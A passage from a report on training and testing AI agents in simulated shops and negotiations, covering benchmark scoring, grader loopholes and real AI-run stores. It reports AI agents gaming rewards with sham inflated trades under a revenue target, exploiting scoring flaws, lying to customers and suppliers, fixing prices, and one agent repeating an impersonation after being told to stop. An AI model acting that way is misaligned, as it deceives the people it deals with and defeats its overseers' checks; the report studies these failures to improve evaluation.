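This is strong evidence that an agent can learn in a container to negotiate with strangers, but the conditions were favourable. Every player wants supply centres and can see who has them, so nobody has to work out what the others want. Negotiation turns lasted five minutes. Cicero considered only how its messages related to the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It also had 125,261 human games to learn from, 40,408 of them with dialogue. No trade ministry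 has comparable data for modelling normal human behaviour.

### Haggling over prices

Researchers have also run competitions for automated negotiators since 2010. In a league that began in 2019, each entrant's program runs a factory and bargains with all its suppliers and customers at once. Its score is its median profit over thousands of simulations with different markets. The best tactics depend on how many rivals and customers a factory has, so even in a closed game, one fixed way of bargaining is unlikely to suit every market.

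E-Commerce Bench measures bargaining more exactly, because each supplier's hidden minimum price is known. One supplier opens at ¥149.81 for an item that sells for about ¥199.75, and its minimum is ¥101.27. The two sides therefore have about ¥98.48 to divide, and an agent that accepts the opening offer gets about half. Across all honest suppliers, the best bargainer of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, captured 81% of the available range on average, and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, captured 60%. The supplier program holds out longer against an agent that concedes quickly, which is useful practice because people often do the same.

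The models were much worse at using what they had learned. Fan and colleagues compared the price of each repeat order with the best price the agent had already got from that supplier, then made the same comparison with the agent's prices shuffled into random order. Sixteen of the 18 models overpaid more in the actual order than in the shuffled one, so they tended to lose discounts they had already won. Training could probably improve this, because the simulator can easily reward an agent for keeping a good price.

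Even in a shop, though, agents that bargain well don't necessarily do well overall. Claude Opus 4.7 finished in the middle of the field on total assets, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but came seventh at bargaining. The honest suppliers almost never walk away, so agents get little practice here with a counterparty that would rather have no agreement. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with these suppliers, 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the agent refused.

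In CoffeeBench, a simulated coffee market, language models negotiate freely on both sides. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made offers averaging 15% below the farms' asking prices, compared with 2–9% for other models. It paid about $4 a kilogram, while the others paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that the farms had only two roasters to sell to, so this gain came largely at the farms' expense. Sonnet's advantage was in driving a hard bargain, which is a different skill from finding the trade in the tariff and quota example that is worth 80 points to both sides.

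CoffeeBench also shows how much the lesson a model learns can depend on which model it negotiates with. The roasters' sham sales under a revenue target, for example, depended on which model GPT-6 Astra proposed them to. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of GPT-6 Astra each agreed in all three runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two of three, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. RL would therefore reinforce proposing sham sales if the partner were one of the willing models, but not if it were Sonnet.

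In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then haggled for them for a week, without consulting them, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, and employees exchanged only the goods traded in one of them. Delegating the haggling to software made it possible to copy a real market, because people haggling for themselves in all four would almost certainly have carried what they learned from one to another.

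In two of the copies, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference after the researchers adjusted for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. People with Haiku mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus.

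The experiment doesn't show how either model would fare against a human negotiator, because models negotiated on both sides. In one case the bargaining went smoothly, but the agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and the bargaining couldn't make up for what they had left out.

### Is bargaining a general skill?

Some of a negotiator's work is much the same in every deal. She looks for issues that matter more to one side than to the other, concedes slowly, remembers past offers and checks whether a deal can pass at home. A builder can vary the countries, issues and parliaments over thousands of episodes so that an agent has to ask about them instead of assuming. Cicero's results against strangers make it plausible that such practice would help. So does Opus's advantage over Haiku in haggling over used bicycles,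 since both are general-purpose Anthropic models. These results fit the claim that bargaining skill is general, at least when the goals are clear and the other side behaves roughly as people do.

The objection is that these games define in advance what each side wants, which a trade negotiator spends most of her time finding out. In Diplomacy everyone's goal is public, in E-Commerce Bench it is reduced to a minimum price, and in Project Deal a short interview established it beforehand. Belland's agriculture minister might accept a smaller quota in exchange for faster border inspections, because one port in his district depends on them. Discovering that could matter more than any skill in making offers. A simulated Belland includes such a port only if somebody put it there, and the real Belland may have a different problem.

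For a trade agreement as a whole, this objection is stronger than the case for general skill. The months of consultation before talks open and the average of 27 months between signing and implementation are mostly about interests and politics, and the bargaining games include neither period. Practice in games could still make an agent better at asking the right questions and at exchanging offers once it has the answers. The size of any improvement is unknown, because none of these experiments trained a model on bargaining games and then measured its results in live talks between organisations.

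A ministry could make a simulated negotiation more realistic by building the simulator from its own files. Officials who have dealt with Belland for 20 years know which of its ministries disagree, which industries can block a vote and which past promises still cause resentment. They could write several versions of the Belland government and let an agent practise against all of them. The agent's preparation would then be about as good as the officials' knowledge.

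## Whether the result can be scored without being gamed

A shop's profit can be gamed, even though it makes a shop look easier to score than a treaty. The figure depends on the method used to value whatever is left when the episode stops, and training pushes an agent towards whatever raises profit under that method. The builders Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, and one interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

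### What a business is worth on the last day

A training episode ends when a real shop would keep trading, so the score depends on how the grader values what is left. Suppose a shop starts the month with $10,000 in cash and stock that cost $10,000. An agent that sells all the stock at half its cost finishes with $15,000 in cash. A grader that counts only cash records a gain of $5,000, although the business has lost $5,000. If the grader also counts stock at its purchase price, the agent can spend $8,000 on jackets nobody wants without lowering its score. Neither rule accounts for customers the shop has lost.

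In SMB Bench, the simulated produce wholesaler, Bansal and colleagues use a fuller formula:

profit = closing value − opening value

= revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation − operating costs − lost orders

Produce counts as an asset until it sells or spoils, so buying it doesn't by itself change the profit. Waste includes a write-down of closing stock that customers are unlikely to buy in time. If 300 kg of tomatoes remain and customers are expected to buy only 200 kg before they expire, the grader writes off 100 kg. Compensation is 5% of the value of any goods missing from a restaurant's order on the day it was due. The charge for lost orders applies when earlier short deliveries have led restaurants to order less. It covers 28 days of lost orders, at 30% of their price.

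This last charge changes which decision is more profitable in the final week. Suppose a restaurant orders $1,000 of produce that costs the wholesaler $700, and the agent is missing $100 of the order. Buying the missing goods locally, at about 2.54 times their $70 wholesale cost, costs $178, a loss of $78. Delivering short costs only $5 in compensation. If the restaurant then cuts its weekly orders by a quarter, the charge for lost orders is $250 × 4 × 0.30 = $300.

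| Decision in the last week | Effect on profit without the charge | Effect with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the missing goods | −$78 | −$78 |
| Deliver short | −$5 | −$305 |

The formula still leaves out some later effects of the agent's decisions. If the restaurant never returns to its old level, a year of lost orders at the same rate would cost $3,900, but the score deducts only four weeks of that loss. Walk-in shoppers who find empty shelves come back as usual. The researchers tried a rule that made these shoppers react, but dropped it because it did too little damage in their simulated shops. The agent also earns nothing for ordering produce for the morning after the quarter ends.

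That last omission may have affected training. Among the continuations that Bansal and colleagues used to train their model, those that beat the archived run ordered about 100 kg less over the final five days than those that didn't. Ordering less makes sense when the business is about to stop, but a real wholesaler would start the next day with little stock. If the starting days were spread evenly between day 60 and day 85, the last five days made up about 29% of the mornings on which the model practised, compared with 6% of a full quarter.

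A builder could hide the end date so that the agent never knows when running down the stock would raise its score. Or the builder could have a fixed script run the business for another month and add that month's profit to the score. The score would then include some of the cost of empty shelves and lost customers, and a script costs almost nothing to run. It would still miss most of the cost of a bad five-year lease, which would fall after the extra month.

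### How StoreBench turns a shop into a score

Raghuvanshi and colleagues combine three measures into the StoreBench score:

score = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

Business measures how much the shop's net assets grew. Reliability is the average of the share of orders shipped on time and the share of returns handled properly. Continuity is the share of half-day windows in which the agent was on duty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model in the short scenarios, scored 0.614 for business, 0.852 for reliability and 1 for continuity:

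0.7 × 0.614 + 0.2 × 0.852 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.700

A gain of $8,000 might be excellent during a trade war and poor in a quiet month, so the researchers scale the business measure separately for each scenario and random seed. They run six scripts through the shop. The growth achieved by a script that attends but never acts becomes 0, and the growth of the best script becomes 1. If the idle script loses $4,000 and the best script gains $16,000, an agent that gains $8,000 scores

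(8,000 + 4,000) ÷ (16,000 + 4,000) = 0.6

The grader cuts off results below 0 and above 1.

The weights determine how much extra profit makes up for worse service. In this example, shipping another 10% of orders on time adds 0.2 × ½ × 0.10 = 0.01 to the score, the same as earning another $286. An agent that learned this rule would let those orders run late whenever doing so saved more than $286 after fines. Raghuvanshi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgment. Doubling the weight on reliability and reducing the weight on business to compensate doesn't change the ranks of the top four models or the last one. This supports using the score to rank existing models, but a model trained on the score could adapt to the weights.

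Before grading, the software settles the shop's accounts by fining it for overdue orders, escalating returns the agent ignored, and valuing goods in transit at a clearance price. These rules stop an agent from quitting to escape its obligations, but only those obligations that fall due before the episode ends. Unsold stock is also valued at its clearance price. If a jacket costs $20 and would fetch $8 in a clearance, an agent that still holds it at the end loses $12, even if a customer would have paid full price the next day. This rule stops agents from hiding bad purchases as unsold stock, but it also gives them a reason to stop restocking as the end approaches.

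### Looking for tricks before training finds them

The StoreBench grader originally had many more loopholes. Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 early attempts and searched the code for further flaws. They listed nine flaws, of which seven let agents gain an unearned advantage and two harmed honest agents.

Several of the loopholes involved the end of the episode. The continuity measure divided by the number of windows an agent had played instead of the number in the task, so an agent could leave after five of 60 windows and get full marks. Ending the episode also cancelled open orders without a fine, and in 478 of 756 attempts the shop escaped at least five obligations this way. An agent that merely fell behind got the same benefit, so these 478 were not necessarily all attempts to cheat. Other loopholes came from measures that ignored failures, or from rules that applied in one part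 of the shop's software but not in another.

The two errors that penalized honest agents could have done as much harm in training. Because of a rounding mistake, the payment system rejected some full refunds and accepted smaller ones. An agent trained on that version could have learned to underpay customers because full refunds sometimes failed.

The researchers fixed each flaw and wrote a test that runs whenever the code changes. They also wrote the "exploiter", a script that tries every trick on the list each time they recalibrate the scores. After the repairs it averages 0.04, against 0.46 to 0.76 for the three honest scripts that run the shop. The researchers require the exploiter to score below every honest script, but that can't include the script that does nothing, because it scores 0.

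The exploiter shows that the known tricks no longer work, but there may be others that aren't on the list. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also looked for shortcuts to a higher score in one scenario, using 300 episodes of random actions and 300 in which a program made small changes and kept those that helped. The best scores were 0.21 and 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72. A language model in training can search better than either method, because it can read the shop's rules and reason about them. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking an environment against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

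The upper limit on the business measure gives some protection against tricks nobody has found, since even an enormous false profit can't score above 1. But an agent also gets no extra reward for running the shop better than the best script. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.976 in the full-year scenario requires a business measure of at least 0.966, so it can gain almost nothing more on that measure. The half-day wealth rewards described earlier have no such limit and leave out service, so an agent exploiting a loophole could earn a much larger reward under them.

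### Profit earned through misconduct

A grader can calculate profit correctly and still reward conduct that no honest owner would accept. In the main runs of CoffeeBench, the simulated coffee market, Sugiura and colleagues told the agents to maximise net income and saw no misconduct. They then ran 30-day tests in which they gave both coffee roasters a target higher than any model had reached without one. They threatened to replace any agent that missed the target and left the choice of method entirely to the agents.

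Two copies of GPT-6 Astra, acting as coffee roasters, were given a revenue target of $20,000. Each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue, though neither was any richer. Sugiura and colleagues then changed the target to $8,000 of net income. In one run, the roasters sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each sale cost the seller about $7, so each roaster recorded a profit of nearly $12,000, and the coffee it had bought stayed on its books as a $12,000 asset. One roaster turned away real orders because filling them would have used up the overvalued coffee.

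| Target, with GPT-6 Astra running both roasters | Runs with inflated trades |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3 of 3 |
| Revenue, with a warning that an auditor will review all trades | 0 of 3 |
| Revenue, with a sentence prohibiting fraud | 0 of 3 |
| Net income, without revaluing stock at the end | 3 of 3 |
| Net income, with stock revalued at recent market prices | 1 of 3 |

Revaluing the stock removed most of the benefit, much as SMB Bench's write-down does. But the agents switched to a weaker loophole. They stopped selling their speciality coffee to retailers before the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

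A one-sentence warning or prohibition worked better, at least over three runs each. The agents then tried to raise revenue by selling real coffee below cost, and their average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300, short of the target. RL could undo this. If a trainer gave a reward of 1 for reaching $20,000 and 0 otherwise, honest attempts would usually get 0, and an occasional inflated trade would get a large positive advantage. For the prohibition to hold, the reward also has to penalize breaking it.

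Sugiura and colleagues can detect these trades because the simulator's data include every price and what customers would pay. Lies and broken promises are harder for a program to score. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has reported many of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017 over a simulated year, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Inc., Andon Labs found that Opus also lied to customers about refunds and to suppliers about exclusivity, and exploited a desperate rival.

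In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one contest where each model bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished that contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later took part in similar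 schemes.

These results don't show that dishonesty earned Opus 5 its lead, since three models in one contest can differ in many ways. Misconduct also hasn't risen steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other deceptive practices of earlier Claude models. It also earned less, but honesty may not be the reason, because at its highest effort setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

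A simulator can make some of this conduct unprofitable, as StoreBench does with its fines for ignored returns. A builder could also have suppliers check claims about rival quotes, because the simulator has a record of the real quotes. But penalties inside the simulated world need time to take effect. An agent that breaks a truce on the last day keeps the extra sales, and its rivals have no chance to retaliate. To penalise a lie directly, the grader has to find it among thousands of messages, which in practice means using a language model to read them.

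### Scoring a deal with no agreed measure

A trade agreement has no single profit figure to use as a score. Suppose a deal earns Ardia's machine makers $100 million and costs its beef farmers $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If the government gives farmers' losses double weight, the same deal counts as a loss of $20 million. Economists can improve the two estimates, but the weight on farmers is a political choice.

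A trainer could use any of four kinds of score.

| Score | When it is available | How an agent could raise it without a better deal |
|---|---|---|
| Experts apply a rubric, a list of criteria with points | Hours or days after the talks | Add clauses that meet the criteria but commit nobody to anything |
| A language model applies the rubric | Minutes after the talks | Do the same, and write in a style the model overrates |
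| An economic model estimates the effect | Minutes after the talks | Favour terms whose benefits the economic model exaggerates |
| The deal is ratified and lasts | Years after signing | Agree on so little that nobody objects |

Experts are probably the best judges of an unfamiliar clause, but they are slow. StoreBench's training run had 1,080 attempts. If an expert takes two hours to read one negotiation, scoring that many would take 2,160 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Training needs the scores after each round, so the trainer would have to employ many experts at once and keep their standards consistent.

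A language model can score all the attempts overnight. Barber and Denain describe a language model working from a rubric as one of the two typical kinds of automatic grader, along with software tests. The model's errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 negotiated deals are good and the grader is wrong 5% of the time. It approves 19 of the 20 good deals and 49 of the 980 bad ones, so 72% of the rewards go to bad deals. If half the deals were good, only 5% of the rewards would go to bad ones. This calculation assumes that the errors are random, but in training they soon stop being random because the agent learns which bad deals the grader approves.

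StoreBench, SMB Bench and CoffeeBench all calculate their main scores from accounts, so their results don't measure how reliable a model judge would be over a long episode. In SMB Bench, models often failed to act on their own notes, so a judge that relied on the notes would have rated them too highly. The reasoning summaries that AI companies provide would not have helped. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions for which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had recorded in their notes why they held back an order. None of the summaries gave the reason, while DeepSeek's full reasoning gave it in 43 of 45 comparable cases. A few summaries, 0.35% of about 208,000, described events unrelated to the task, such as producing forbidden content, so a judge that relied on them could penalise an agent for something it never did.

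Asking the parties whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem either. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Similarly, a minister who never learns what the other side would have conceded may be as satisfied with a poor agreement as with a good one.

Ratification and survival are harder to fake, but they come years too late for training. A simulated parliament can vote at once, though its vote depends on rules the builder wrote. Scoring deals by whether they are ratified and last also favours modest ones. If Ardia raises its beef quota from 10,000 to 10,100 tonnes and Belland cuts its machine tariff from 20% to 19%, both parliaments may approve the deal and later governments may leave it in place. An agent rewarded only for ratification would learn to propose deals like this one.

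A ministry could reduce the problem by setting the points for each result before the talks, as in the tariff and quota game. A program could then add up the points and check that the agent stayed within its mandate. Officials would still have to judge any clause that nobody had foreseen. The ministry could test how reliable those judgments are by having two officials separately accept or reject the same 50 draft deals. If they disagree on 15, no automatic judge can agree with them more than 85% of the time on average.

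## Whether what is learned carries over to real work

An agent can earn a high score in a simulated shop without cheating and still run a real one badly. Training is useful to a shopkeeper or a ministry only if it transfers, meaning it improves the agent's work on tasks or in settings that weren't part of the training. Researchers have tested transfer mostly within simulators, where tests are inexpensive, and have much less evidence from work with real customers.

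### New tasks in the same shop

Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on five StoreBench tasks, each lasting 7 to 15 days. They then tested it on the 11 scenarios, each lasting 30 to 45 days, that they had used to compare other models.

The model learned nothing in the first four of the 36 rounds, because nearly every attempt got a business mark of 0. The researchers then lowered the minimum mark to −2. In the earlier scoring example, an idle shop loses $4,000 and the best script gains $16,000. With those figures, six attempts that give equally good service but lose different amounts would score as follows.

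| Change in the shop's wealth | Official business mark | Advantage | Extended business mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$6,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +1.46 |
| −$8,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.88 |
| −$10,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.29 |
| −$12,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.29 |
| −$14,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.88 |
| −$16,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.46 |

All six shops do worse than an idle one, but the extended mark lets the algorithm reinforce what the least bad attempts did. The floor of −2, here a loss of $44,000, also limits how far one very bad attempt can lower the group's average. Raghuvanshi and colleagues used the extended mark only for training and kept the official score for the test.

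| Measure over 99 test episodes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.136 | 0.373 |
| Episodes that ended in profit | 3% | 72% |
| Episodes that passed | 0 | 3 |
| Orders shipped on time | 65% | 89% |
| Returns handled properly | 16% | 45% |
| Average half-day window reached | 33 | 47 |

The improvement is too large and too consistent to be luck in the test. The score rose in 31 of the 33 combinations of scenario and random seed. But the trained model still scores below the 0.463 average of the script that ships everything without making any decisions.

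Based on the published figures and the weights in StoreBench's scoring formula, better reliability accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.237 increase and longer attendance for about 0.02. The remaining 0.16 must come from the business mark, which rose from almost nothing to about 0.24. Yet the model rarely changed prices or restocked, and it placed fewer purchase orders than before. It probably made more money by shipping orders customers had already placed and avoiding fines. It also got through more of each episode before reaching the 150-turn limit, which left fewer orders unattended.

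The "cold-start" scenario, in which the agent has to rebuild the shop, separates routine work from commercial judgement. The script that ships everything scores 0.10 and the checklist script 0.13, while smart-triage, the script with the best rules of thumb, scores 0.74. Good routine work earned almost nothing here, and the model's score fell from 0.110 to 0.082 after training.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues think learning to price and source goods probably takes longer training. Episode length may matter too, because an order for new stock has little time to earn back its cost in a seven-day episode. A model trained on such episodes may learn to stop ordering, and would then do the same in a 45-day scenario.

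The test was also close to the training, with the same shop, market and three random seeds. The official score rose by 0.39 on the training tasks, from 0.22 in the first four rounds to 0.61 in the last ten, and by 0.24 on the new scenarios. This comparison is rough, because shorter tasks fit more easily within the turn limit.

Some side effects of training could matter more in a real shop than in a simulated one. After training, 19% of the model's turns contained emphatic and sometimes garbled text, up from under 1%. The model wasn't penalized for this because nobody in StoreBench reads that text, but a real supplier or colleague might have to. In 8 of the 99 episodes, the model also stopped using its tools after about twelve windows, which it had never done before training.

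These results come from a single run that the researchers adjusted by hand. In SMB Bench, the produce business, Bansal and colleagues' trained model likewise kept its commitments more often at a business it hadn't practised on, though its gain in profit could have been due to chance. Both models became more dependable at routine duties, but neither study shows that a model learned to trade well.

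### Generated companies and an independent benchmark

Jeong and Yoon trained models in the companies they had generated automatically, then tested whether the training carried over to EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark built by other researchers. It covers office work such as email, calendars, personnel records and customer service.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.3 | 15.7 |
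| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with another RL algorithm | 24.8 | 28.3 |

The larger model improved in all eight areas of the benchmark, by 0.2 to 6.3 points with GRPO. The smaller model improved in seven, rising from 23.9 to 33.3 on email, but fell from 9.2 to 5.6 on customer service. The training brought the smaller model roughly level with its predecessor, Qwen3-4B, which is about the same size and scored 15.3 in the benchmark's published results.

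The smaller model's training run used only 3,200 tasks, spread over 2,313 companies, of the 43,300 that Jeong and Yoon had generated. With eight attempts at each task, the run had 25,600 episodes. Each episode allowed at most 20 rounds of tool use, so all were short compared with a month in StoreBench.

The training also improved results unrelated to business. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the small model's score rose from 45.9% to 56.0%. Jeong and Yoon take this as a sign that varied business worlds teach general skills. But almost any RL on checkable tasks might have helped, for instance by teaching the model to finish its answer before running out of space. The share of its responses that ran out of space did fall substantially during training. A comparison model trained for equally long on non-business tasks would help separate these explanations.

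Office procedures are a promising case for transfer because companies keep similar records. An agent that has learned to update the accounts after a refund in one company can look for the same link between refunds and accounts in the next. But the generated companies have no active market, so the result is evidence about back-office work, not trading.

### A full year in a different harness

Raghuvanshi and colleagues didn't train any of the seven models in StoreBench's shop, so the high scores in the full-year scenario measure skills the models already had. They don't show that skill learned by running a shop for a month carries over to a year.

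The ranking also changed. Qwen3.8-Max moved from fourth to second and Muse Spark 1.2 from last to fifth, while Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from fifth to last. The order of the top four means little, because only 0.01 separates them. Gemini fell because it spent four attempts waiting for a nonexistent program to run the shop. In the other five it averaged 0.799, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake in one of its nine attempts, declaring the shop finished about halfway through the year.

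The researchers tested only two of the four combinations they would need to separate the effect of length from that of the harness.

| | Goose, which keeps the whole history | Claude Code, with long thinking and summaries of the history |
|---|---|---|
| 30–45 days, mostly with scripted shocks | 0.387–0.700 | no result |
| 365 days, no scripted shocks | no result | 0.496–0.976 |

The extra time may also have helped, since a bad first month ruins a 30-day episode but leaves eleven months to recover in a year-long one. Running the short scenarios in Claude Code would show how much the harness contributes.

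Harnesses matter for training because a model can carry over habits that suit its old tools better than its new ones. In the short scenarios, every model could use the shop's tools directly or control them with scripts from a command line. Four of the five models with unreleased weights almost always used the command line. Raghuvanshi and colleagues suggest that extensive training on command-line tasks might explain the preference.

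Working from the command line may be a habit that helps with repairing software, but it seems to have sometimes done harm in running a shop. Muse Spark 1.2 averaged 0.34 when it worked from the command line and 0.43 when it used the tools directly. Gemini averaged 0.55 from the command line and 0.89 with the tools, though it used the tools directly in only two attempts. Both models sent large batches of shipments and refunds based on outdated information. But Claude Opus 4.8 used the command line in nearly every attempt and came second, so it isn't always a handicap.

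Qwen3.5-27B was trained and tested in the same harness, so its results can't show whether a better routine learned with one set of tools would carry over to the different software a real shop might use.

### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

Andon Labs has tested AI agents in both simulated and real businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 made a large profit in the company's vending simulation. Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, which put an agent named Claudius in charge of a real vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. At first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. In another trial, *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated an agent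 into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Claudius began on an older model than Opus 4.6, so these results don't measure the gap between simulation and reality. But customers at Anthropic could argue with the agent, whereas those in the original Vending-Bench only made purchases. A model could therefore do well in the simulation without learning to refuse a discount to a persuasive customer.

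Andon Labs then moved on to harder businesses. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Andon Labs found its simulated results convincing enough not to repeat the real vending tests, and quotes the company's researchers as saying that vending machines are "too easy for them now". That conclusion assumes that a good score in the simulation means good performance at a real machine, which a new real test would have checked.

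### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent named Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff.

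The shop hasn't made a profit. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, put the early loss at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 budget was left, according to an SFGate article quoted on Slashdot. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, so if Luna pays the rent from its budget, rent could account for most of the $40,000 spent. The balance doesn't separate rent and fitting-out from trading losses, and a human owner might also have lost money in the first five months.

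In its best-known mistake, Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no further action. Andon Labs finally told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended firing the employee, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

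The Stockholm café opened the same month under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona used employees' names in emails to the alcohol licensing department, expecting a faster reply. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name.

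Despite that title, the early finances were weak. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports sales of more than $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money went on setup, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the café can support itself.

Some of the failures in these businesses resemble failures in simulators, while others depend on things the simulators leave out.

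| What happened in the real business | Closest match in a simulator |
|---|---|
| Luna lost track of its own attendance policy | In SMB Bench, models recorded a problem and carried on as before |
| Mona wrote to officials under colleagues' names | In Vending-Bench 2, models lied to suppliers and customers |
| Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle | In StoreBench, models more often ordered too little |
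| Mona ordered eggs for a café without a stove | None, because the simulated shops have no kitchen |
| Luna mistook an electrical cover in a photo of the floor for a loose coaster | None, because the agents work from text and records |

The matches are loose, since different models ran different businesses, but they suggest that simulators can reveal weaknesses in memory and honesty before an agent meets real staff. Buying the eggs was a different kind of mistake, which a simulator would have revealed only if its builder had listed the café's equipment and thought of an agent buying food that nobody there could cook. Now that Mona has made the mistake, it is easy to add to a simulator. Observer reports that Andon Labs wants to use what it learns in the shop to improve its benchmarks.

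### What one public trial can show

A single trial can show that something is possible. Luna found contractors, dealt with suppliers and recruited staff, so a current model can do these jobs at least once with human support. A trial can also expose mistakes nobody predicted, which Andon Labs says is the purpose of the café.

One trial can't show how good the agent is, because there is no matching shop run without it. A comparison would need similar shops on similar streets, some of them run by human managers. The San Francisco shop also attracts customers, including journalists, because an AI runs it. This publicity may bring in buyers who wouldn't otherwise have come, or visitors who look around and buy nothing.

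Human help makes the results even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so an agent's mistake can't cost them their wages. This protection is sensible, but it means the company does part of an employer's job. Luna's *On Running a Real Business*, an essay published under the agent's name, claims full responsibility for the shop's results but also describes asking the company's human "Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. The staff's account is more useful, because a language model's account of its own independence is weak evidence. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that he sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because following them would leave the sales floor unattended. He felt almost as if he were running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist.

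The arrangement can also hold the agent back. SFGate's reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although the clerk was standing at the counter. Sales lost to that procedure are weak evidence of whether Luna chose the right stock or prices.

Andon Labs stands to gain from the publicity, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company. But the company has published embarrassing failures, and screens in the shop display the shop's sales to the dollar. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for outsiders to use Pion, the platform it runs its businesses on, partly to observe many more experiments. With more firms, the results would depend less on one street or one clerk. But owners who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so a fair comparison would still require assigning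 agents to firms at random.

Even a large profit at Andon Market wouldn't show that simulated practice had caused it. Luna and Mona run on general models from Anthropic and Google, and those companies' customers can't tell which environments the models were trained in. To measure how much practice carries over, Andon Labs would need to compare two versions of the same model, only one of which had practised in a simulated shop.

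### Why simulation carried over to robots

Robotics engineers have carried skills over from simulation to reality. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then turn those of a real one. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the training covered only the handling. During training, the researchers varied properties such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers, and widened the ranges as the hand improved. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 turns, but in only 20% when it needed the maximum of 26, because the hand often dropped the cube or got stuck.

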